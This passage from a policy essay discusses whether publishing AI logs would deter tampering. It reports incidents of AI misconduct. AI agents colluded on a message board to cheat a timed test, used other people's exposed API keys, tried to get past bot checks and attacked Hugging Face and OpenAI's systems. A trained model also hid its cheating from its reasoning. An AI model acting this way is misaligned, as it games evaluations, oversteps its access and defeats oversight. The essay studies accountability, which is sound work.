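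3. Someone who is able and willing to check the record does so.
4. The check exposes manipulation.
5. Exposure costs the deployer more than the manipulation gains.

In 2025 comments on a draft report about AI policy for California, the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that developers would probably be more reluctant to skip safety tests before a release if they had to admit it publicly. That seems right for a company that tells the truth when the law requires it. But a company willing to lie about its tests would worry only if someone could find out.

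### How much checking is enough

In the simplest model of deterrence, which economists have used since Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, manipulation doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose softening one logged answer saves the bank $200,000 in compensation. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will notice, a penalty of more than $400,000 should stop her. If she thinks the chance is 1%, the penalty would have to be more than $20 million. The penalty includes all the consequences of exposure, such as fines, lost customers and the loss of her job.

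The manager and the bank may weigh a cover-up differently. If the bad advice alone would get her fired, she has little more to lose by hiding it, even if the cover-up could cost the bank far more than it saves.

Suppose that outsiders check a random 1% of the bank's published records and that a check always reveals an alteration. Each altered record then has a 99% chance of going unchecked, so if the manager alters k records, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^k. The table applies this formula to three schemes that would each gain the bank $1 million in total.

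| Records altered | Chance of catching at least one | Penalty needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $100 million |
| 10 | About 10% | About $10.5 million |
| 100 | About 63% | About $1.6 million |

Random checks therefore work well against a bank that softens its advice to hundreds of customers, or a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but they are unlikely to catch a manager who alters a single record because a lawsuit depends on it. Outsiders would have to check half of all records to have an even chance of catching her. Checks also miss some alterations. If a check reveals an alteration only half the time, the chance of catching someone who altered a hundred records falls from 63% to 39%.

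The way to catch rare alterations is to target checks at disputed or consequential records. A customer with a receipt goes straight to her own record. If 30% of customers with a serious complaint compared their receipts with the log, altering one such customer's answer would carry about a 30% risk of detection, and a penalty of roughly $3.3 million would outweigh a gain of $1 million. Journalists also start with the decisions that matter most, such as a refusal already in the news. A regulator could inspect every record connected with a death, an arrest or a lawsuit, and only a sample of the rest.

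### Keeping decisions off the record

A duty to publish gives people a reason to write less down. Axon's product manager cited "disclosure headaches" as a reason not to store Draft One's original drafts.

Officials can also tailor the record to the people who will read it. The DOGE staff who asked ChatGPT about humanities grants presumably didn't expect scholars to see the prompt. Officials who expect publication could choose the grants in a meeting and then ask the model to justify the choices. The published log would pass every cryptographic check but wouldn't show who had made the decision or when.

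Training can also make a model's reasoning look acceptable without changing what the model does. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model in training whenever its chain of thought mentioned plans to cheat on a task. The model often went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. A company that trained its models to write presentable transcripts, knowing that the public would read them, might unintentionally get the same result.

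These are good reasons to doubt that a duty to publish would work alone. It needs to be paired with a duty to record, like the one in SB 524 that seems to have changed Draft One. A law could go further and make a decision invalid unless it was logged first, much as Ojewale and colleagues suggest for the approval of new deployments.

An agency that wants to screen thousands of grants quickly needs the software, which can keep a log. But no law can ensure that private conversations are logged. As with random checks, the decision most likely to go unrecorded is a single important one that a few people can settle by talking.

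A law can also require the wrong records. Shen and colleagues call this the specification gap, where the required disclosures can't achieve the law's stated aim. It is the first of three fallacies they describe in laws on AI training data. The second is the enforcement gap, where nothing ensures that disclosures are accurate, and the third is the impact gap, where accurate disclosures change nobody's behaviour.

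Supporters of California's AB 2013 wanted it to protect personal data, among other things, but it only requires developers to say whether their training data contain any. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her own data would need a way to search the data, which no current policy requires. Lobbying was partly responsible for this gap. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, legislators changed the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary".

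A law on logs could fail in the same way. If it required "logs" without specifying the system prompt, the inputs and the human approvals, a deployer could comply by publishing only time stamps.

### Publication laws that people ignore

Medicine offers a good test of whether organisations obey a duty to publish records that may embarrass them. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last patient's final check for the trial's main outcome. A later rule, in force since 2017, settled which trials the law covers and allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

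In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results under the rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and on time or late for 63.8%. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, and found no sign that it had collected any. They run a public website that names each overdue trial and ranks the sponsors. They described the site in 2018, but the share of trials reported on time stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019. The public list doesn't seem to have worried many sponsors, although nobody knows what they would have done without it.

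Some of this is probably neglect rather than concealment. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few, which suggests that having staff who know the rules helps.

Reporting has improved only modestly since. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were very likely to fall under the law. It selected studies somewhat differently from DeVito and colleagues, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

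Still, a weakly enforced duty seems to be much better than none. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted summary results for 46% of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, compared with 77% in earlier research on trials covered by a legal or funding mandate. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the trials it covered, almost all of them outside the American law, had no results on the American registry in October 2020. These comparisons don't prove that the mandates made the difference, because the trials and their sponsors differ in other ways.

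The most encouraging result comes from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which compared trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the 2007 law applied. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of 101 earlier trials and for all 41 later ones. Of the 29 earlier trials that did not clearly favour the drug, 17 were missing from the journals or published with a misleading interpretation, compared with 1 of the 6 such later trials.

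This is the closest the trial research comes to measuring a fall in manipulation. But six trials are too few to be sure there was one, and the companies behind them had a special reason to avoid manipulation because they were seeking FDA approval for a drug.

AI logs should be easier to publish than clinical trial results in one respect, because software writes logs automatically while someone has to prepare a trial's results. Removing personal details from logs may still take work. But outsiders can tell when a trial's results are overdue because the sponsor has already registered the trial and its dates. Nobody could have compiled a list of overdue logs for Canada's immigration department without knowing which AI systems it runs. A duty to publish logs therefore needs a public register of systems, or deployers could ignore the duty without anyone noticing.

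### Who reads the logs

The public logs of website certificates are the best evidence that outsiders will read published records. From January 2015, Google's Chrome browser required companies to log every "extended validation" certificate, a kind that involves stricter identity checks. That September, according to SecurityWeek, Google discovered from the logs that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had prepared one for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec replied that its staff had made it for internal testing.

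Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the knowledge of the website owners, who included Google and the browser company Opera. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), Google found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs. Google shared these with other browser and software makers on 6 October. On 12 October Symantec announced that it had found another 164 certificates, covering 76 domains.

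Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates Symantec's test certificates to 2009. The practice had gone on for about six years when it was discovered, within nine months of Chrome's logging rule. Google could also use the logs to check Symantec's first admission, which turned out to be incomplete.

The Symantec case is strong evidence that publication helps people detect misconduct. It is weaker evidence that publication deters it, because Symantec prepared the google.com certificate after the logging rule took effect, and the certificate went into the log. Staff who thought they were running a harmless test had no reason to worry that others might read about it.

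Website owners don't always check the logs. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, runs certificate logs itself, but it learned from outsiders about twelve unauthorised certificates for one of its best-known internet addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certificate authority called Fina issued them between February 2024 and August 2025.

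Cloudflare admitted, "We failed three times," according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and it had not set up enough filtering to pick out the important alerts from the very large number of certificates it manages. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it had overlooked them for a year and a half despite its expertise and obvious interest in public records. A hospital patient or a visa applicant is likely to be worse at spotting problems in such records.

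Shen and colleagues' impact gap is partly about this problem. American home buyers can face 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and so do little to stop predatory lending. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosure laws to serve journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain the material to everyone else. The same people would be the natural readers of AI logs, if someone funded the work.

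AI logs are harder to read than certificates. A certificate is short and names a website, whereas a transcript may run to hundreds of pages. AI models could do some of the reading, for example by searching a million entries for approvals that came seconds after an officer opened the file. If a model wrongly flagged one entry in a thousand, people would have a thousand innocent entries to check. The model would also miss any lie that looked like an ordinary entry.

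### What a check can reveal

Some public records are false in ways that readers can't detect. Shen and colleagues cite random tests by the FDA in 1994, which found that 48% of food products had labels that misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. Any shopper could read the labels, but showing that they were wrong required laboratory tests. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped checking labels at random.

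In *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, Bernard (2024) notes that outsiders can rarely verify the figures that social media companies publish about themselves. Bernard expects AI companies' figures to be just as hard to verify unless the law requires audits or independent access.

Readers can test more in a log with published roots and customer receipts than they can on a food label. They can also learn more if the deployer has to state in advance what it will report. The evidence for this comes from heart research.

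Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

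All the later trials had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Registration required researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Without that requirement, they could measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever looked best. A useless drug with a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome has a 64% chance of appearing to help on at least one of 20 unrelated outcomes.

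Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to call that outcome the main one, the later trials might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones. This supports the view that registration had stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. The later trials were no less likely to compare the treatment with a placebo, so tougher comparisons don't explain the fall. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't claim registration caused the change. Their caution is justified, because there were only 55 trials and much else changed around 2000, but the twelve secondary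 results suggest that registration was probably part of the explanation.

For AI, the study supports making deployers announce beforehand which events they will log and which results they will publish. Suppose a bank promises to report how many of its chatbot's mortgage recommendations its underwriters later judge unsuitable. If it switched to reporting customer satisfaction after a bad quarter, readers would notice. Announcing these choices does nothing about forged entries, just as registering a clinical trial can't show whether the patients' data are real.

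### The price of exposure

Exposure had serious consequences for Symantec. Boing Boing (2017) reports that the company fired an undisclosed number of employees in October 2015 and that Google then pressed it to undergo a costly audit. An independent researcher found further evidence against Symantec in January 2017. The company sold its certificate business later that year, and in 2018 Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old systems.

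According to Cloudflare, Chrome and Mozilla also decided to stop trusting certificates issued after November 2024 by another authority, Entrust, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. Browser makers can do this without a court, and a certificate that browsers reject is almost useless.

Few AI deployers have to satisfy anyone who can reject their work. Police in King County do, because prosecutors there refused AI-assisted reports. Kémy Adé had no such power over the immigration department handling her application, because she couldn't apply to another one.

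The FDA can penalize sponsors for overdue trial results but has rarely done so. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices to sponsors since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties lists the eight formal notices and no fines. It also lists response letters for six of the eight, usually dated within a year of the notice. A formal notice may therefore get a sponsor's attention without a fine, but a sponsor with overdue results has little reason to expect such a notice.

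A developer may rationally prefer to break California's disclosure law, AB 2013. The state would probably have to enforce it through a general law on unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues point out that a full disclosure could help someone sue the developer over copyright or privacy, where it could lose far more.

The first responses to AB 2013 fit this account. OpenAI posted a short, general document, and Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI products. Anthropic gave the most detail. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the published documents is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers train their models.

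An accurate log could be even more costly to its owner than a summary of training data. If the bank's log shows that its chatbot gave bad advice to 500 customers, all 500 can use it as evidence against the bank. In the deterrence model, the compensation the bank avoids is part of its gain from tampering. A fixed fine for missing or false records would therefore deter the bank least when it had the most to hide. A better rule would increase the penalty with the harm, or let a court presume that a missing record supported the customer.

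Exposure may also do a government very little political harm. An administration that campaigned against diversity programmes might lose few supporters over the news that it used ChatGPT to find grants to cut. In the NEH case, a court imposed the consequences.

### What the public adds to a regulator

A regulator could inspect the same logs in confidence, without exposing the people named in them. It could read the parts that a public version leaves out, question staff and compare the logs with other records. If it had enough staff of its own and examined every serious complaint, publication would add little to the chance of catching the bank's manager.

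Even then, the people affected would know some things the regulator doesn't, as Adé did about her own job. But they need only their own files to spot such an error. The stronger reason for wider publication is to reach people who don't know they have a complaint, and readers who might notice a pattern across many cases. Publicity also makes the deployer lose customers, on top of any fine the regulator imposes.

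The public also can't easily tell whether a confidential regulator is competent. A captured regulator, meaning one that serves the organisations it is supposed to supervise, might produce the same reassuring annual report as an honest one. Publishing some of the underlying records lets outsiders check a few cases and compare their conclusions with the regulator's. DeVito and colleagues could document the FDA's inaction because the registry was public. If sponsors had sent their results to the FDA in confidence, nobody outside would have known how many were missing.

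The FDA's inaction continued after it became known. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes a petition in which the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to publish its preliminary notices and fine sponsors who ignored the law. The FDA agreed to publish the notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. The FDA was passive and not necessarily captured, but a captured regulator would be at least as hard to push into acting.

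If the regulator won't act, publication deters manipulation only if someone else can act. American food law offers a partial model. Consumers have no federal right to sue over a misleading food label, but competitors do, and in 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over the label of a pomegranate drink. A law on AI logs could give a similar right to the people affected by a decision, with damages large enough to make a case worth bringing. This right would matter most when the deployer is part of the government, because the regulator and the deployer may then answer to the same minister.

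## What released records have shown so far

Some AI records have become public even without a general duty to publish them. Journalists and researchers have obtained officials' chats with AI through freedom-of-information requests, xAI has published the instructions for its chatbot Grok, and volunteers have found traces that AI agents left on public websites. The officials' chats mostly show ordinary office work, and none is as damaging as the ChatGPT prompts in the NEH case.

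### A British minister's questions

Peter Kyle, then the UK's secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. In January 2025 Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist reporting for New Scientist, asked Kyle's department (DSIT) for his full ChatGPT history. DSIT refused in its *Response* (2025) because the work would cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of staff time. Kyle's history mixed official and personal chats, and officials would have had to convert OpenAI's metadata file before they could read and sort it.

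The officials offered to release the plain text of Kyle's official chats instead. Someone requested it the same day, and DSIT released it on 11 March. Kyle had asked ChatGPT which podcasts would suit a minister with his responsibilities, why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. ChatGPT gave ten reasons for the slow adoption and some possible policies, including government grants.

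The Independent, crediting New Scientist, reported that the minister, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. This fairly describes the business question, but the release contains no sign that he followed the advice or presented it as someone else's. To find out, a reader would have to compare ChatGPT's answer with the department's later policy papers.

The release contains the input and the output, two of the seven records that could explain Kémy Adé's immigration refusal. It has no dates or model version because the department left out the metadata. The department also decided which chats were official, and outsiders can't check how it did so.

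Other people then asked DSIT for more and got almost nothing.

| What the requester wanted | Answer |
|---|---|
| Official chats of four other DSIT ministers with ChatGPT or any similar system | DSIT refused, calling the request vexatious because of the work involved |
| Official ChatGPT chats of all DSIT ministers | DSIT pointed to Kyle's chats and stated that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially |
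| Ministers' chats through government email accounts, December 2024 to March 2025 | DSIT held none |
| Chats of any UK minister with any chatbot, plus related policies and emails | DSIT refused because of the cost |
| Internal emails and messages that linked to the New Scientist story | DSIT refused, again calling the request vexatious |

DSIT gave the first two answers on the same day, and they are hard to reconcile. In the first, it said officials had found "a substantial volume of data" about the four ministers, but in the second it said those ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. The first request also covered other AI systems, which might explain the difference. But in refusing that request, DSIT advised the requester to narrow it to an email with a particular subject line, though he hadn't asked for any emails. Officials may have copied the text from their refusal to release the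 internal messages, in which case the "substantial volume" might not have been chats.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers both the prompts that staff write for work and the text they get back, according to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office. If an AI tool stores old conversations, the public body must search it when a request covers them. Officials can't withhold an AI's answer just because it contains errors. The guidance also advises public bodies to move official chats into their own records systems and set a period for keeping them. That would have made Kyle's history much easier to release, because someone would already have separated the official chats from the personal ones. Public bodies can still refuse requests that are vexatious or would exceed the cost limit.

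Requests under Scotland's own information law have turned up no chats. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025), officials reported that ministers had not opened ChatGPT on government-managed devices since the start of 2024. But the government keeps access logs for only six months, so the logs for most of 2024 should have been gone by April 2025, when it gave this answer. The logs also wouldn't show a minister using ChatGPT on her own phone. When someone later asked for transcripts from the first half of 2025, the government replied that it had none, relying on ministers' own statements that they didn't use such tools for government business.

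### City logs from Washington State

American requests have produced far more records. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports that two public media outlets, KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully, releasing chats from nearly every department.

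In most of the chats, city staff used ChatGPT for mundane tasks such as fixing code, formatting spreadsheets, summarising meetings and making emails sound friendlier. They also gave it harder work, such as writing the criteria for judging contracts, analysing public comments and suggesting policy questions about a draft law to protect tenants. The cities redacted some chats, including code for tracking homeless encampments and details of an active police investigation.

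The journalists learned most by comparing the logs with documents the cities had sent out. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, signed a letter supporting a grant application by the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. Her assistant had asked ChatGPT to write the letter, and about half the sentences in the final version fully or partly matched the chatbot's text. In Everett, ChatGPT wrote an entire letter from a three-sentence prompt. The mayor, Cassie Franklin, signed the letter, which urged a congressman to back a bill on police drones.

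Neither letter mentioned AI, nor did any other document the journalists reviewed. State guidance recommends an AI label, and since July 2024 Everett's own guidance has called for one on AI-generated material that the city releases for public policy decisions.

These letters are at most a mild form of laundering. Mayors have always signed letters their staff wrote, and Lund said she reads every AI draft from top to bottom. An email to an elderly Bellingham resident who couldn't afford his utilities is more troubling. An official pasted the man's message into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response", and the chatbot's reply included "I hear your frustration." Sympathy is worth something only if somebody feels it, so the man had more reason than the congressman to care who wrote to him.

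The logs also show staff checking the AI's work. When an Everett employee asked ChatGPT to analyse 29 public comments on the city's development plan, it reported significant concern about the pace of growth. The employee objected that the comments seemed to support more housing, and ChatGPT offered to redo the analysis. Other staff caught invented airport statistics and a citation to a document that didn't exist. A deployer whose staff make such checks can therefore benefit from releasing its logs.

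The cities' release included no chats by elected officials, although Lund told the journalists that she used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. She had not been logged in, so the chatbots hadn't saved her conversations. Washington law requires officials to keep most records, but Lund considers these chats "transitory". She says she now makes sure to log in.

Several of the released chats end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export their chat history, probably after hearing about the request. If employees exported their own chats, they could have deleted some first. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a city that collected the logs centrally could more easily rule out such deletions.

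### GovChat

*GovChat* (2026) uses the same method on a larger scale. The researchers catalogued the chatbots in use at 53 federal agencies, in all 50 states and in 77 local governments. They then used public-records requests to collect 3,216 chat threads, dated 2023 to 2026, from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. They describe their study as the first to draw on chat logs to examine how governments use such chatbots.

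Policy analysis accounts for 651 threads (20.2%), contracting for 508 (15.8%), and public outreach for 319 (about 10%). The rest includes ordinary office work such as drafting emails. The researchers found these government uses more prominent than in existing public collections of chatbot conversations.

The researchers also found that 19% of the legal citations the chatbots produced contained errors. An error rate that high matters in contracting or policy work, where officials may rely on the citations. But the figure covers only the chatbots' text, and officials may have corrected errors before the governments published anything. The researchers also report misstatements of law and cases in which officials left value judgements to the chatbot.

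Those value judgements come closest to laundering. If an official asks a chatbot which neighbourhood deserves money first and presents the answer as the city's view, residents can't tell that nobody in the city made the judgement. A thread can show that the official asked, but as with the mayors' letters, someone has to find the final decision to learn whether the answer was used and who appeared to have made the judgement.

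The sample can't show how common any of this is across American government. It comes from five states, contains no federal logs, and can include only conversations that a chatbot saved and a public body agreed to release. Lund's logged-out chats would be missing from any such collection. The missing chats are unlikely to be a random selection, since an official who wanted ChatGPT to justify a decision she had already made would have good reason not to log in. *GovChat* is therefore good evidence that officials use chatbots for serious work and that the chatbots make mistakes in it, but weak evidence that officials rarely use them to hide anything.

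### Pennsylvania's exemption for drafts

The same request may yield almost nothing in another state. WITF, a public broadcaster in Pennsylvania, asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs in 2025. Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, and in February 2026 the state's Office of Open Records largely upheld the refusal. According to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited*, the governor's office relied on two exemptions, one for notes that officials make for their own use and one for internal discussion before a decision.

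There is a reasonable case for both. An official still considering a housing policy should be able to test a bad idea privately, and her questions to a chatbot can resemble notes in the margin of a report. The ruling doesn't make every chat secret. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's news-media association, told WPSU that each chat is presumed public until an agency proves otherwise, and that a policy or press release written with AI is still a public record.

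But the exemptions cover the evidence someone would need to detect laundering, since they may keep private the chats that would show whether a model supplied the reasons for a published policy. The administration's rules make this worse by allowing staff to use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews, so an agency that follows the rules can describe nearly all its chats as drafting. The rules also require staff to disclose any AI-generated content and name the system and version, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do without seeing the chats.

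In the one log the state released, an employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article about land-use reform and then asked whether other states had tried the reforms successfully. Some of the proposals, such as allowing more apartment buildings and requiring fewer parking spaces, resemble parts of Shapiro's Housing Action Plan. The administration said the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan and that it therefore didn't need to disclose any use of AI. The claim about influence is plausible, because housing campaigners have promoted the same reforms for years. One log can't settle the question, but dated drafts of the plan might.

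A narrower exemption would keep an official's exploratory questions private but would stop covering a chat once its text appeared in a published document or an official used it to decide someone's case. The prompt for Franklin's drone letter would then be public, while an abandoned idea for a housing policy would stay private.

### Grok's published prompts

The Grok case involved actual tampering. Grok answers users who tag it on X, Musk's social network. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, and users noticed within hours. The next day xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change had broken its policies and bypassed its review of prompt changes, but did not name the person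 responsible.

It was the second such episode in three months. In February, users had got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

After the May incident, xAI promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub keeps a dated history of changes to each file, so readers can see when xAI altered the published wording. Because publication began only afterward, it did not help expose the incident.

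In early July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Because xAI published the prompt in a public repository, journalists could find the new line and see that xAI removed it on the day of the posts.

On 12 July, xAI attributed Grok's behavior to an update to other code, not to the line that had looked like the cause. It said the update had fed the bot old instructions for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering, so Grok had copied the extremism of some users. If this is true, the bot was running on instructions that xAI had retired, and someone who read only the current published prompt would have blamed the wrong sentence. xAI's account is also the best evidence that Grok's published and running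 instructions have differed, and no outsider seems to have proved a difference.

That same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, but he could see the searches because Grok displayed those tool calls to the user. xAI later added and published an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs.

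Published instructions can also reveal a company's policy when nobody has tampered with them. In January 2026, while Grok was producing sexualised images of real women and children, Ars Technica found safety instructions in the repository for the model to assume good intent when users asked for images of young women. Readers could criticise that policy without knowing how much it had affected any particular image.

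xAI had last updated those instructions about two months earlier. It has released newer models since, including Grok 4.5, and it is unclear whether the repository has kept up. No law requires xAI to maintain it, and an abandoned file looks the same as one that hasn't needed changing. If xAI put a hash of the running prompt in a signed receipt with each answer, users could at least tell when the published copy no longer matched the one xAI claimed to be running.

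### Traces that agents left behind

In September 2026, outsiders began to find records that no AI company had released. Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers to a timed test. The agents were believed to be OpenAI's. Volunteers then found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

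One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report. Another, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had searched the web for exposed API keys, which are passcodes that give software access to online accounts and databases. The agents then used some of these keys to collect data from an FBI crime statistics site. The data was meant for the public, so the agents didn't obtain any secrets this way, but they used other people's credentials.

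Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, collects such findings in its *Incident Investigations*, which listed five by mid-October. The first concerned early agent activity and attempted hacking on urlquery.net, a public service that opens a web address for a user and reports what it finds. The second concerned agents that appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites.

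The other three are posts on a blog for volunteers, and two of them are marked "Model and operator unknown". In one of these, agents analysed a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models. One agent workflow spread its code across 42 web addresses. The other describes a search of five archives of historical newspapers through urlquery, which may be a new task.

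The last post names Grok 4.5 and several models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu. During test runs, they tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency's website and get past checks meant to block bots. Transluce found no proof that any attempt succeeded. Readers can't tell from the models' names who was responsible, because anyone with access to a model can run it on a public test.

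This uncertainty is the main weakness of records found without the operator's help. A trace on a public website can show which page software requested and when, and sometimes what the software was trying to do. It rarely shows who started the agent, what instructions it had or whether its operator noticed. The volunteers had no internal transcripts like those METR examined after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Their findings show that a company's public account of its agents' behaviour can be incomplete, but they don't establish that an operator tampered with records or laundered a decision.

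OpenAI can identify its own agents, so its disclosures can explain what an agent was doing and how the company responded, which a volunteer usually has to guess. It chose six incidents to disclose in September 2026, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many incidents it considered and why it picked these. The company might have chosen the six most serious, or the six that outsiders were most likely to find. As with clinical trials, readers could have judged the selection better if OpenAI had announced its criteria in advance.

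The volunteers' findings are also a selection, because they include only agents that left traces on publicly searchable websites. An agent that broke into a private system might leave no public trace. But OpenAI doesn't control what the volunteers find, so their reports can provide an independent check on the company's account.

A modest legal duty could connect the two kinds of record. When an investigator publishes the time and web address of suspicious activity by an AI agent, each large developer would have to search its logs and state whether the agent was its own. It would also have to keep the relevant logs until the dispute ended. A developer could still lie, but its claim would be specific enough for a regulator with access to its logs to disprove later. If a customer was running the agent on the developer's model, the developer could confirm that the model was its own and name the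 customer only to the regulator.

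## Independent audit access and its terms

Volunteers who find traces of an AI agent can often only guess who started it. An auditor inside the company could find out, if the company lets her see the right records. The public gets only her findings. Unlike a regulator, she usually can't force the company to hand anything over, so how much she discovers depends heavily on the terms she and the company agree on before she starts.

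### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | Tampering or laundering it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | A cheaper model under a better model's name; a published explanation that doesn't match the system's decisions | Anything the system did before the test, and any special treatment of the auditor |
| Reading transcripts and logs | Edited or invented entries, if the auditor has another record to compare; a model's judgement presented as an official's | Conversations that nobody logged or that the company held back |
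| Inspecting training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model; a model that differs from the one named in the log | Who used the model, and why |
| Interviewing staff | Decisions that people made in conversation; who ordered a change; how the company chose the records it handed over | Whatever staff don't know or are afraid to say |

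An auditor could query the Canadian immigration department's tool to learn whether it tends to invent job duties, and the transcript of Kémy Adé's file would show whether it invented hers. The auditor would probably have to ask whether the officer had read the text before approving it.

Outside testers have mostly queried models, often only the final version shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack.

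OpenAI has let some outside testers evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. This access wouldn't have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

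### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three researchers from AI safety non-profits into its San Francisco offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published their report on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's own.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read were from 7 July or later. METR lists seven agreed questions. They covered:

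- which models took part, and what instructions they had
- what the agents did, and how they reasoned about it
- whether they concealed their actions or worked together
- whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour, a question OpenAI asked METR to add

The terms excluded the agents' unauthorised message boards during training, which dated back to May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. They also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to fix the problems.

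The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data. According to The Indian Express, they could study the agents' logs only while they were in the building. They could not query the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had also removed its own researchers' access to that model. They did speak with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

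OpenAI first offered two days and later invited the researchers back twice.

| Visit | Records available | What the researchers could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; all 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | The agents' basic methods, and signs that most of the relevant activity was missing |
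| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, for a total of about 1,300 | A nearly complete chronology |

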